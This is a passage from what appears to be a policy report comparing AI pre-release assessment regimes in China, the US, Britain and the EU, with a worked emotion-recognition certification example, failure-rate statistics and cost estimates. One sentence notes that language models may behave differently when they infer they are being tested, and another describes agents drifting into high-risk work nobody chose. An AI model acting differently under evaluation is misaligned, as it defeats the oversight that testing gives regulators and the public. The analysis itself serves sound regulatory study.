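- At least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. In a sample of at least 300, it may refuse no more than 5%.

The third set stops a provider from passing the second by refusing everything. People also inspect a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the training data, and at least 96% of the items must be free of illegal or harmful content.

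These rules can be tested, whereas an "appropriate level of accuracy" cannot. But a service that falls short of the 90% mark can still pass on a sample of 1,000. One that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time will, by chance, score 90% or more on about one sample in six. If the provider quietly draws three samples and reports the best one, its chance of passing rises to over 40%. The provider also writes the questions, so it can make them easier without breaking any of the numerical rules. The Chinese system therefore needs the officials' own trials of the service, which use questions that are not public.

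By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had counted 302 generative AI services that had completed the filing, 238 of them that year, and it has added more since. Although the process is called filing, a provider can't lawfully open such a service to the public until the authorities accept its file. A commentary from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this as veto power over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. That description is accurate, since the first group of listed risks is political. China has shown that a state can set numerical requirements and put hundreds of services through them in a short time, and that the same procedure works as well for censorship as for safety.

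### The American review under Executive Order 14409

President Trump's administration came into office opposed to AI regulation but later created a pre-release review. The order establishing it, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was signed on 2 June and published in the Federal Register. It covers only the most capable models and only their ability to attack computer systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

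The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for testing cyber capabilities. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and defends military networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

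Under the voluntary framework that goes with the benchmark, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The public may have to wait longer than the 30 days, because the partners get the model first in a limited release.

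The order does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. Its threshold only determines which models the government would like to see, and the order does not tell officials what to do with a model that turns out to be dangerous. On paper, the American review gives the government access and a chance to prepare its defences, but no ruling on whether the model is safe. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one anyway without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

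Lawyers noticed early that the order might have more force than its wording suggests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, called it voluntary in form but drew attention to the institutions it builds, including a government-managed review window.

### Voluntary on paper

Events in June made the question practical. Adam Conner describes them in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Mythos's hacking abilities had alarmed officials in April. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. On 8 July,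 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

Hale (2026) reports in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that in the same weeks the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

Conner concedes that none of these steps amounts to licensing on its own, but argues that together they do. The government now decides which models count, who gets them early and when the public may have them, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto involuntary regime of preapproval, and Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

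The OpenAI case is the strongest evidence for this view. OpenAI wanted an open launch but held back for nearly two weeks because officials asked it to, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the delay "bad news". The Anthropic case is less clear, because the government already had the legal power to impose export controls and might have used it without any review programme. Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer has to consider both cases, and refusing would be risky.

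The American system also lacks safeguards that make ordinary licensing tolerable. An applicant for a medicines licence knows the criteria, gets a decision with reasons and can challenge it. The White House finished its framework at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but kept it secret. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

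Conner's main worry is abuse. Under secret rules, a president could give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold up one company's model while a favoured competitor releases its own. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration has been fighting Anthropic in court over a separate dispute with the Pentagon, so it isn't far-fetched to worry that a safety review could be used to retaliate against a company. Conner wants Congress to give the executive temporary power to restrict dangerous models, along with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

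### Who checks the NSA

Another objection would apply even under an administration that everyone trusted. Mingyan (Iris) Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark has a flaw, no expert outside the agency is in a position to catch it. The order does have three departments develop the benchmark and requires the director to consult others, but the director makes the final determination, and everyone involved works for the same president.

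A benchmark that misses a new type of attack would let a dangerous model through without a review, and one that is too sensitive would delay harmless models for a month. In the EU, by contrast, standards bodies write the detailed requirements, notified bodies apply them, and accreditation bodies check the notified bodies. This division of work is slow, as the missing standards show, but an assessor has no reason to defend a bad requirement that another body wrote.

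Liu proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessments. These centres are non-profits, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that work under long-term government contracts. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the government's programme for approving cloud services. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners, because nobody can currently tell why one company qualifies and another doesn't.

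The proposal deals with commercial pressure better than with official pressure. The centres depend on the government for their contracts, and Liu counts their existing relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage. A laboratory that gets much of its income from the Department of War may hesitate to report that the NSA, which is part of that department, has built a poor test. Even so, a second team with security clearance would probably catch technical mistakes, and nothing in the current system ensures that anyone will.

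### Britain's testers and the limits of consent

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up by the government after the first AI safety summit in 2023, tests frontier models before release with the developers' agreement. That agreement proved unreliable in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute because it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got access, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle. American agencies were to go first "because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute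 for the second time in a month.

The White House reversed its decision within about two weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that American developers could again give the institute early access. A few days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The June order had placed no comparable obligation on developers.

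The September request had some justification. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous in anyone's hands until the software's owners have fixed them, and every extra group of testers is another place from which the model could leak. But the institute lost its access through no fault of its own and had no say in the decision to restore it. Without a legal right to see a model, even a state examiner with excellent staff depends on the goodwill of the developer and, if the developer is foreign, of the developer's government.

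### Private assessors and state reviewers compared

| Arrangement | Who examines the system | Are the criteria public? | Can the examiner block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified body | A private firm that the provider chooses and pays | Yes, as far as standards exist | Yes, by refusing the certificate |
| EU assessment under the AI Office | A notified body acting for the Commission, at the provider's expense | Yes, as far as standards exist | Yes |
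| China's filing | The provider tests, then officials check | Yes, but not the officials' own questions | Yes, by not accepting the file |
| US review under the June order | National security agencies | No | Not under the order, though the government has used other means |

Examiners face pressure under either approach. A notified body has a commercial reason to pass a system, while a government agency may have political reasons to pass one company's model and delay another's. Commercial pressure is easier to reduce, because legislators can stop providers from choosing their own assessors. Reducing political pressure requires review by courts and published decisions, and a national security agency will resist both.

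Which body has the right expertise depends on the system being checked. The NSA knows how real attackers work and what they already have, and no private certifier could match that. But for software that reads X-rays, a body that has spent years on medical devices would be a much better choice. Using a state examiner doesn't guarantee expertise. The EU's evaluation unit for frontier models had 36 staff when it got its new powers in August, according to Stan.

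China and the United States both have a legitimate reason to keep test questions secret. If developers know the exact questions, they can train a model to pass them, and a benchmark of cyberattacks may itself be useful to attackers. But this doesn't justify hiding the threshold, the procedure or the reasons for choosing trusted partners. China publishes its pass marks while officials keep their questions secret, and the United States could do the same without helping attackers.

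The power to refuse is the weakest part of the American approach in law and perhaps the strongest in practice. A European notified body can withhold a certificate under a published procedure, and the provider can appeal. The June order gives officials no such power, yet two of the world's leading developers had releases restricted within a month of it. Developers can't plan around a power like that, and the public can't rely on it, since the next administration may not use it.

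Accredited private bodies look like the better choice for recruitment software, medical devices and most other high-risk systems, provided an authority assigns them and repeats some of their work. Models with dangerous cyber capabilities need a state examiner, because the relevant knowledge is secret and a mistake could affect a whole country. That examiner should have a legal right to see the model and stop its release, and a different body should set the threshold.

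## Examining one system step by step

Facial emotion recognition is a useful example to follow through an assessment. The AI Act lists it under biometrics, the only listed area in which a provider may need an outside assessor, and researchers in Austria have already tried to certify such a system themselves. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes their attempt, which used software from an art installation called RIOT. A webcam records a visitor's face as they watch a film, and the film changes course depending on the emotion the software detects.

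Suppose a company wants to sell this software in Europe once the high-risk rules apply. It first has to rule out the uses that the act bans. Since February 2025, the act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes. The company can therefore sell to an art gallery but not to a call centre that wants to monitor its employees' moods. The gallery's use still counts as high-risk, because the act lists emotion recognition as high-risk without limiting it to particular settings.

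### Choosing the procedure

The company would probably prefer internal control, which is cheaper and lets it make the decision itself. But internal control requires a full set of harmonised standards or common specifications, so a company applying today would have to go to a notified body. Even if the set of standards were complete, the Commission could cite a standard with a restriction, and the company would then need a notified body for the restricted part. This rule is in Article 43, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act.

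The company also has to find a body with the right designation. Emotion recognition has its own code, AIB 0203, separate from the codes for identifying people at a distance and for sorting them into categories. A second code, AIH 0204, covers machine learning that processes images and video. A body designated only for remote identification could not take the job, even though both kinds of system analyse faces.

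### The technical documentation

Whichever procedure applies, the company has to write the technical documentation. Annex IV of the act lists its contents under nine headings, starting with a general description of the system and its intended purpose. The assessor judges everything else against that purpose, so its wording matters. If the company wrote "measuring audience response" instead of the narrower "adapting a film to a viewer's facial expression", the purpose could also cover a shop that films its customers, and the company would need evidence for that use too.

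The longest part describes how the company built the system. It covers the design choices, what the model optimises for, where the training data came from, and how people labelled and cleaned the data. It must also include the test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. For the RIOT software, this part would have to explain where the photographs of faces came from and who decided which ones showed fear.

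Annex IV then requires the provider to describe the system's limits, including its accuracy for the specific groups of people the provider intends it to be used on. The provider must also explain why its performance measures suit the system, which lets an assessor challenge a provider that reports only a flattering average. The remaining headings cover risk management, changes over the system's life, the standards applied or the solutions used instead, the declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring the system after release.

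### Checking one's own system

Internal control, set out in Annex VI, has three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

The provider must have tested the system to fill in the file, but none of these steps under Annex VI requires anyone to repeat those tests or run different ones. If the engineers measured the wrong thing, the reviewers can confirm that the file is complete and still miss the mistake. A careful company would give the review to people who didn't build the system, but Annex VI doesn't require this.

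### What a notified body can examine

Annex VII divides the outside assessment into an audit of the company and an examination of the system. For the audit, the company submits its quality management documents, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each one. The notified body decides whether the company's quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons.

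After approval, the company must tell the body about any planned change to its quality management system, and the body decides whether a reassessment is needed. The body also carries out periodic audits, for which it may visit the premises where the company designs and tests its AI systems, and it can run further tests on certified systems. Annex VII sets no interval for these audits, so one body could audit a company every year and another much less often.

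For the system itself, the assessor starts with the file but may go well beyond it. Osborne Clarke's copy of Annex VII describes several levels of access:

- Where relevant, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if necessary through a remote connection.
- It can demand more evidence or further tests from the provider.
- If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
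- It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

The restriction on the last kind of access protects trade secrets, and it would probably do little harm for the emotion system. An assessor can learn most of what matters by running the software on new faces and recording its outputs, as long as these include a confidence score for each face. But if a system's faults appear only under rare conditions, inspecting the model could save a great deal of testing, and having to exhaust every other method first would seriously hinder the assessor.

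The duty to run its own tests most clearly separates a notified body's work from a review of documents. But in the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues, several activities classed as tests, including stress testing and simulated attacks, involve establishing whether somebody has carried out such a test. An assessor could do this by reading the provider's reports. Annex VII requires the assessor to run its own tests, but only if it finds those reports unsatisfactory.

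### From the verdict to the CE marking

If the system doesn't meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data, and the company has to retrain the system before it applies again. For a small image model, retraining might take a few weeks, most of it spent finding better photographs.

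The company can appeal under Article 44, but the article doesn't specify who hears the appeal or how quickly. The company could also try another notified body. It can't apply to two at once, because it must declare in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application elsewhere. But Annex VII has no equivalent of the lift rule that sends a failed applicant back to the same body. The first body must report its refusal to the others, so the second can find out about it, but may still reach a different conclusion.

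If the system passes, the body issues a certificate with its conclusions and any conditions. The certificate lasts up to four years for listed uses such as this one, and up to five for AI in regulated products. Renewal requires a reassessment. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the company corrects the problem by a deadline.

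The company then signs the EU declaration of conformity and keeps it available to the authorities for ten years. The declaration identifies the system, the standards applied, the notified body and the certificate. It also states that the company issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility", so the company remains responsible even with an outside certificate. Next, the company adds the CE marking, followed by the notified body's identification number. For software that customers use online, the marking is digital and must be easy to reach through the interface or a machine-readable code.

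Before release, the company also has to register the system in an EU database. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of Annex VIII, the entry includes the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the declaration, a scan of the certificate with its expiry date, and the instructions for use. The technical documentation stays private, but a gallery visitor could still learn about the software's accuracy from the instructions, which have to state it. Police and border systems go in a section of the database that the public can't see.

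The act allows one exception to this sequence. A market surveillance authority can authorise a system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The authorisation is temporary, and the authority may grant it only after concluding that the system meets the requirements. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system before requesting authorisation.

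### What happened when researchers certified their own system

No emotion recognition system has to go through this procedure yet, so the Austrian study is the nearest thing to a trial run. Autischer and colleagues used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire. Assessors collect evidence on six aspects of a system: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The team assessed only reliability and fairness, partly because they lacked time.

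The software's original emotion model was no longer under development, so the team first rebuilt it. This baseline version sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with 53.88% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its confidence in its answers was about 27%, barely more than if it had assigned equal probability to all four emotions. An earlier assessment, based mostly on documents, had recorded the accuracy but missed the low confidence, which the team discovered only by running the model.

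Another measure, entropy, showed the same thing. Entropy is higher the more evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With four answers it can't exceed about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, and the baseline scored 1.38.

The original data also did not record the age, sex or race of the people photographed, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well for everyone. The team added a third collection of photographs, labelled all the images with these characteristics and trained a larger model. It also made altered copies of the photographs to imitate poor lighting, blur, headscarves and caps.

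| Measure | Baseline model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Trainable parameters | about 1,700 | over 300,000 |

The improved model was right for 69.78% of female faces and 66.22% of male faces. Its accuracy was nearly 70% for white people, 67% for Asian people and 62% for African-American people, but 45.61% for people aged 70 or over. The team could not find more photographs of older people and left this problem unsolved. It noted that older people were not the installation's main audience and that other uses would require a solution before certification. Apart from that limitation, the team judged the differences acceptable and concluded that the model satisfied the catalogue on both aspects.

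The model clearly improved, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so part of the 14-point increase may reflect the new photographs. Another AI model produced the labels for race, sex and age, and its mistakes carry over into the fairness results. Higher confidence isn't always an improvement either. If 78.7% is the average over all test images, the new model is overconfident by about ten percentage points, whereas the old one was very underconfident. A calibration test would have shown how closely each model's confidence matched its accuracy.

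The verdict also depended on a minimum accuracy of 60%. No law or harmonised standard sets that figure or defines an acceptable gap between groups, so a stricter assessor could have failed the same model on the same measurements.

Autischer and colleagues state that their exercise doesn't establish legal conformity. The harmonised standards were incomplete, and the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and doesn't replace the act's assessment procedure. A real provider would still need a quality management system, full technical documentation, a monitoring system and the formal assessment. EN 18286, cited since then, helps only with the quality management system.

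The study does show the value of running the system. Annex IV would have exposed the missing information on age, sex and race, because it requires accuracy figures for specific groups. But Annex IV has no heading for confidence, so a provider doing an internal check could have described the baseline model's accuracy correctly without noticing that the model gave the four answers nearly equal probability.

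### How many trials are enough

The improved emotion model gets nearly a third of its test images wrong, so an assessor could measure its error rate to within about five percentage points using 400 images. Rare failures require much larger tests. To show with 95% confidence that a hospital alarm misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergencies, an assessor would have to test it on about 30,000 emergencies, and the alarm would have to catch every one.

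If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. For the alarm, each trial is an emergency, so the assessor would have to monitor many more than 30,000 patients to observe enough of them.

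A single failure changes the result considerably. The assessor now has to find the failure rate at which the chance of seeing no more than one failure is 5%, and the bound rises to about 4.74/n. After 30,000 trials with one failure, it stands at about 1.6 in 10,000, so the alarm has not met its limit. The exact formula, which deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, uses for certifying AI systems, works for any number of failures. At 95% confidence it gives roughly these figures:

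| Failures in the test | Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 105,100 |

After one failure, a provider might want to run 17,400 more trials and hope for no further failures, but the assessor has to plan for this in advance. An alarm that misses exactly 1 in 10,000 emergencies has a 5% chance of passing the original test. If the provider may extend the test after one failure, that chance rises to about 7.6%, because the alarm has a second opportunity to pass by luck.

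Good systems can also fail the test. An alarm that misses 1 in 30,000 emergencies is three times better than required, but it has a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. A provider that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a much safer system than the limit requires or pay for a much longer test.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent. Ten photographs of the same face are not independent trials, and neither are altered copies of one photograph. The Austrian team used altered copies to expand 23,630 original images to 259,930, which is a sensible method for training. But a test on 30,000 images made the same way would contain only about 2,700 different photographs, so it would provide much less evidence about new faces than 30,000 independent trials would.

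### When the test cases differ from real use

The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a face analysis system passes 30,000 trials in good light without a failure. In real use, one case in ten occurs in dim light, where the system fails once in 100 cases. Even if it never fails in good light, its overall failure rate is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the limit, and more trials in good light would not reveal it.

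deVadoss gives a general rule for the size of this error. It can be no larger than the share of cases that the test assigned to the wrong conditions, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates in those conditions. In the example, the test put 10% of the cases in the wrong light, and the failure rates differ by one percentage point, which gives the same 1 in 1,000. The rule is helpful because an assessor can estimate how wrong the mix might be even without knowing it exactly.

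A test can also miss failures concentrated in a small group. In one of deVadoss's calculations, the permitted failure rate is 5%, and a system fails in 2% of cases for most people but 15% for a group that makes up 1% of users. The system still passes a test of 400 cases about 85% of the time, because only about four of those cases come from the group. To give the group its own guarantee, the assessor would need 312 cases from it, which would take a random sample of about 31,200. Recruiting members of the group directly requires far fewer cases, so it would be fairly easy to measure the emotion system's weakness with older faces by photographing a few hundred older people.

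Emotion recognition has a more basic problem. A trial counts as a failure only if somebody knows the right answer, and in these datasets the right answer is a label attached to a photograph. The model can match every label and still be wrong about what the person felt. Statistical analysis can't fix this, so an assessor first has to decide whether the labels measure what the product claims to detect.

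### What a test before release can't settle

Even a well-designed test reflects only the conditions at the time it was run. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) discusses software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. The software passes extensive tests and is certified. Then a respiratory disease breaks out that mainly affects older people, and the patients arriving at the hospital no longer resemble those in the training data. The software hasn't changed, but the evidence behind its certificate has become less relevant.

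Other software can change a system's surroundings too. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital that connects four AI systems from different companies. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to decide how sensitive its alarms should be on the ward. The fourth uses the third to help manage beds. If the first company retrains its system on newer patients, its estimates may improve while the alarms get worse, because the third company tested its product with the old estimates.

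Each of the four systems may have passed its own assessment, and the update may have been legal. Someone would need to test the combination, and the hospital is probably the only party that knows how the parts fit together. Schnurr doesn't settle how the companies and the hospital should divide the responsibility.

New uses are harder to anticipate with general-purpose AI because it was never assessed for one particular purpose. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its employees a general assistant. Personnel staff still rank job applicants themselves, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. If this turns the assistant into a recruitment system, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and needs a conformity assessment. If it doesn't, software that nobody has assessed for recruitment may still influence who gets an interview.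 Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. That is a fair concern, but a high threshold would give companies an easy way to avoid assessment.

This is more difficult with agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. An agent with access to a company's files and email may start doing work in a high-risk area without anyone having chosen that use. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that the provider can't trace. It advises providers to start with an inventory of everything the agent can do, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The inventory gives an assessor something definite to examine, but it goes out of date when someone connects a new tool.

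Language models can also behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them, so good results before release may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Changes after approval

A provider needs a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

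The assessment procedure determines who applies this definition. If a notified body certified the emotion system, the company must tell that body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the company itself decides whether a change requires a new assessment.

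Schnurr works through a realistic case in a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Three of its members, Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported the project. In the case, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. It later uses the software to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a function that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification because they introduce a new purpose and new kinds of data that the original assessment didn't cover.

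Smaller changes are less clear. The retailer might use the software for all its vacancies, retrain it on the last 12 months of applications, or lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. Lowering the score involves no new code or data, only a setting that the vendor provided, but it could affect who gets rejected. The vendor might also replace the underlying language model with a newer one, which could change the software's accuracy considerably. Schnurr's answer in each case depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated.

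That gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly at the start. A sentence such as "the provider will periodically improve the model" would cover almost any change without giving an assessor useful information. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes, their effect on performance and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. The assessor should insist on limits, for instance that a retrained emotion model may not lose more than two percentage points of accuracy for any age group.

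Ferrario approaches the same problem by asking when an updated system is still the same system. In the triage example, the company responds to the outbreak by retraining the software overnight for about a month. It also adds new fairness rules and changes how the software explains its decisions. Hospital engineers make their own changes too. Accuracy stays stable and the company insists that the product is unchanged, but many doctors think it needs a new assessment.

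Ferrario would compare the system's function, the commitments it must satisfy (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability) and how well it satisfies them before and after the changes. By this test, the triage system has probably become a new one, unless the company planned the changes in advance. The test rightly covers more than accuracy, since the doctors complained that the system's explanations had stopped being useful. Taken literally, though, it requires performance to stay the same, so even a clear improvement would produce a different system, and regulators would need to allow a range of performance levels.

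The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to AI medical devices in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in 2022. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application for the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the device and its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

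For example, a plan could let a company use scans from additional hospitals to retrain its tumour-detection software, provided that each new version finds at least as many tumours in a fixed set of test images. Such a plan would not cover extending the software to a different disease.

The European rule on planned changes has a similar purpose but a weaker safeguard. The FDA reviews every plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. Under the AI Act, a notified body would see the plan in the technical documentation, but a provider that uses internal control writes and approves its own plan and later decides whether an update fits it. Publishing the limits of each plan in the EU database would help a little, because customers and authorities could compare those limits with the changes the provider made.

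### A certificate with a failure rate and an expiry date

In October 2026, deVadoss proposed replacing the fixed verdict with a more limited claim. The claim would be that a particular configuration fails less often than a given limit, at a given level of confidence, for a declared mix of uses and until a certain date. The configuration includes the model version, prompts, tools and memory. If any of these change, if monitoring raises an alarm or if the date passes, the claim lapses and a fallback, such as a human decision, takes over. deVadoss compares this to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

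To keep the declared mix accurate, the regulator would compare it with real use and charge a penalty for the difference. An independent auditor would also select cases at random from actual use and keep the selection secret until afterwards. The audit would then include dim rooms as often as they occur, which addresses the dim-light problem. Some of this evidence would arrive only after release, so the regulator would still need an ordinary test to decide whether to allow the release.

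deVadoss criticises the AI Act for giving no confidence level and no expiry date. The first criticism is correct. The second is only partly so, because a notified body's certificate expires after four or five years at most. But a provider that uses internal control gets no certificate, and its declaration has no end date. The criticism therefore applies to most of the listed uses, including recruitment, education and credit.

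The proposal would be demanding to run because every change of configuration ends the claim. A company that updates its software monthly would need an audit every month, and frequent audits create more chances for a bad version to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated 24 successive audits in which the unacceptable versions had a failure rate exactly at the limit. When each audit allowed a 5% risk of error, 94% of the acceptable versions passed, but at least one unacceptable version also passed in 23% of the runs. Halving the permitted risk with each successive audit reduced that figure to 1%, but then only 21% of the acceptable versions passed.

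Monitoring also had trouble detecting smaller increases in the failure rate. When the simulated rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the alarm went off after 55 cases on average. When it rose to only 8%, the alarm went off within 1,000 cases in fewer than half of the runs. All these figures come from simulations, and deVadoss did not test the method on a real AI system.

It would suit some products better than others. A lender eventually finds out which borrowers repay, so an auditor can check at least the loans the lender granted. For the emotion system, the auditor would need recordings of gallery visitors and some way to establish what they had felt, which would be intrusive and probably impossible. Legislators could still adopt just the simplest parts. The EU declaration of conformity could state the measured failure rate, the confidence level and the conditions of the test. A declaration based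 on internal control could expire after four years, as a notified body's certificate already does.

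## Estimating the money, staff and time

Almost every safeguard in an assessment takes an expert's time, whether it is repeating a provider's tests, finding older people to photograph or deciding whether an update is a substantial modification. The European Commission had to estimate the cost of that time when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its estimates were low, partly because it planned for outsiders to examine only a small share of systems.

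### The options and prices of 2021

The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems. It had also considered a voluntary label, separate laws for particular uses, binding rules for high-risk systems without the codes, and binding rules for all AI. It estimated that the high-risk rules would cost companies between €100 million and €500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for outside assessments. Binding rules for all AI would have cost about €3 billion, plus €1 billion to €3 billion for assessments. These totals assume that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, which was a guess, because legislators hadn't yet settled which applications would count.

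The Commission assumed that a single system costs €170,000 to develop. It priced the work on data at €2,763, documentation at €4,390 and information for users at €3,627, a total of just under €11,000. It then subtracted about a third for work that companies do anyway, leaving €6,000 to €7,000.

It left out another €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, on the grounds that any company has to make its product work. This is only partly convincing, because a sensible company tests its product but may not recruit several hundred people over 70 to find out whether it works for them.

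The Commission expected an outside assessor to charge €3,000 to €7,500 per system for one to two and a half days of reviewing documentation. Auditing the company's quality management system would cost another €1,000 to €2,000 a day. BSI (2025), a British certification company, lists this audit at €2,390 a day in its prices for AI Act assessments, about 20% above the top of the Commission's range.

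The daily rate was therefore roughly right, but the number of days looks far too low. Two and a half days is enough to read a file, but not to run new tests when the provider's own are unsatisfactory, as the act requires. The Commission itself noted that assessing a laptop costs around €25,000 and a basic Dutch cybersecurity assessment averages €40,000. Assessing facial recognition software is unlikely to take much less work.

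The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality reviewers, gave a draft of the analysis a negative opinion.

### Why most providers assess themselves

The Commission considered requiring outside assessment of every high-risk system but decided against it. It reasoned that regulation was at an early stage, the sector was changing quickly and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. It thought internal checks and strong enforcement after release were reasonable in the meantime. For AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, it kept the outside assessments that product law already required.

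The main practical reason for internal control was a shortage of auditors. The Commission had no evidence that companies judge their own systems well. The shortage could be temporary, but internal control does little to end it, because assessment firms have little reason to train auditors when no company is required to hire them.

The Commission also expected a large set of harmonised standards within three to four years, or by 2025 at the latest. By December 2026, the Official Journal had cited one.

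### What the rival estimates count

Most of the public argument about costs goes back to one document, the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, wrote it with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone.

Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, used the study to calculate that the act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. The figure can be reconstructed from the cost per system. Meeting all the requirements, including accuracy and human oversight, costs €29,277 per system, or 17% of €170,000. The higher of two forecasts put AI investment in the EU at €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €31 billion.

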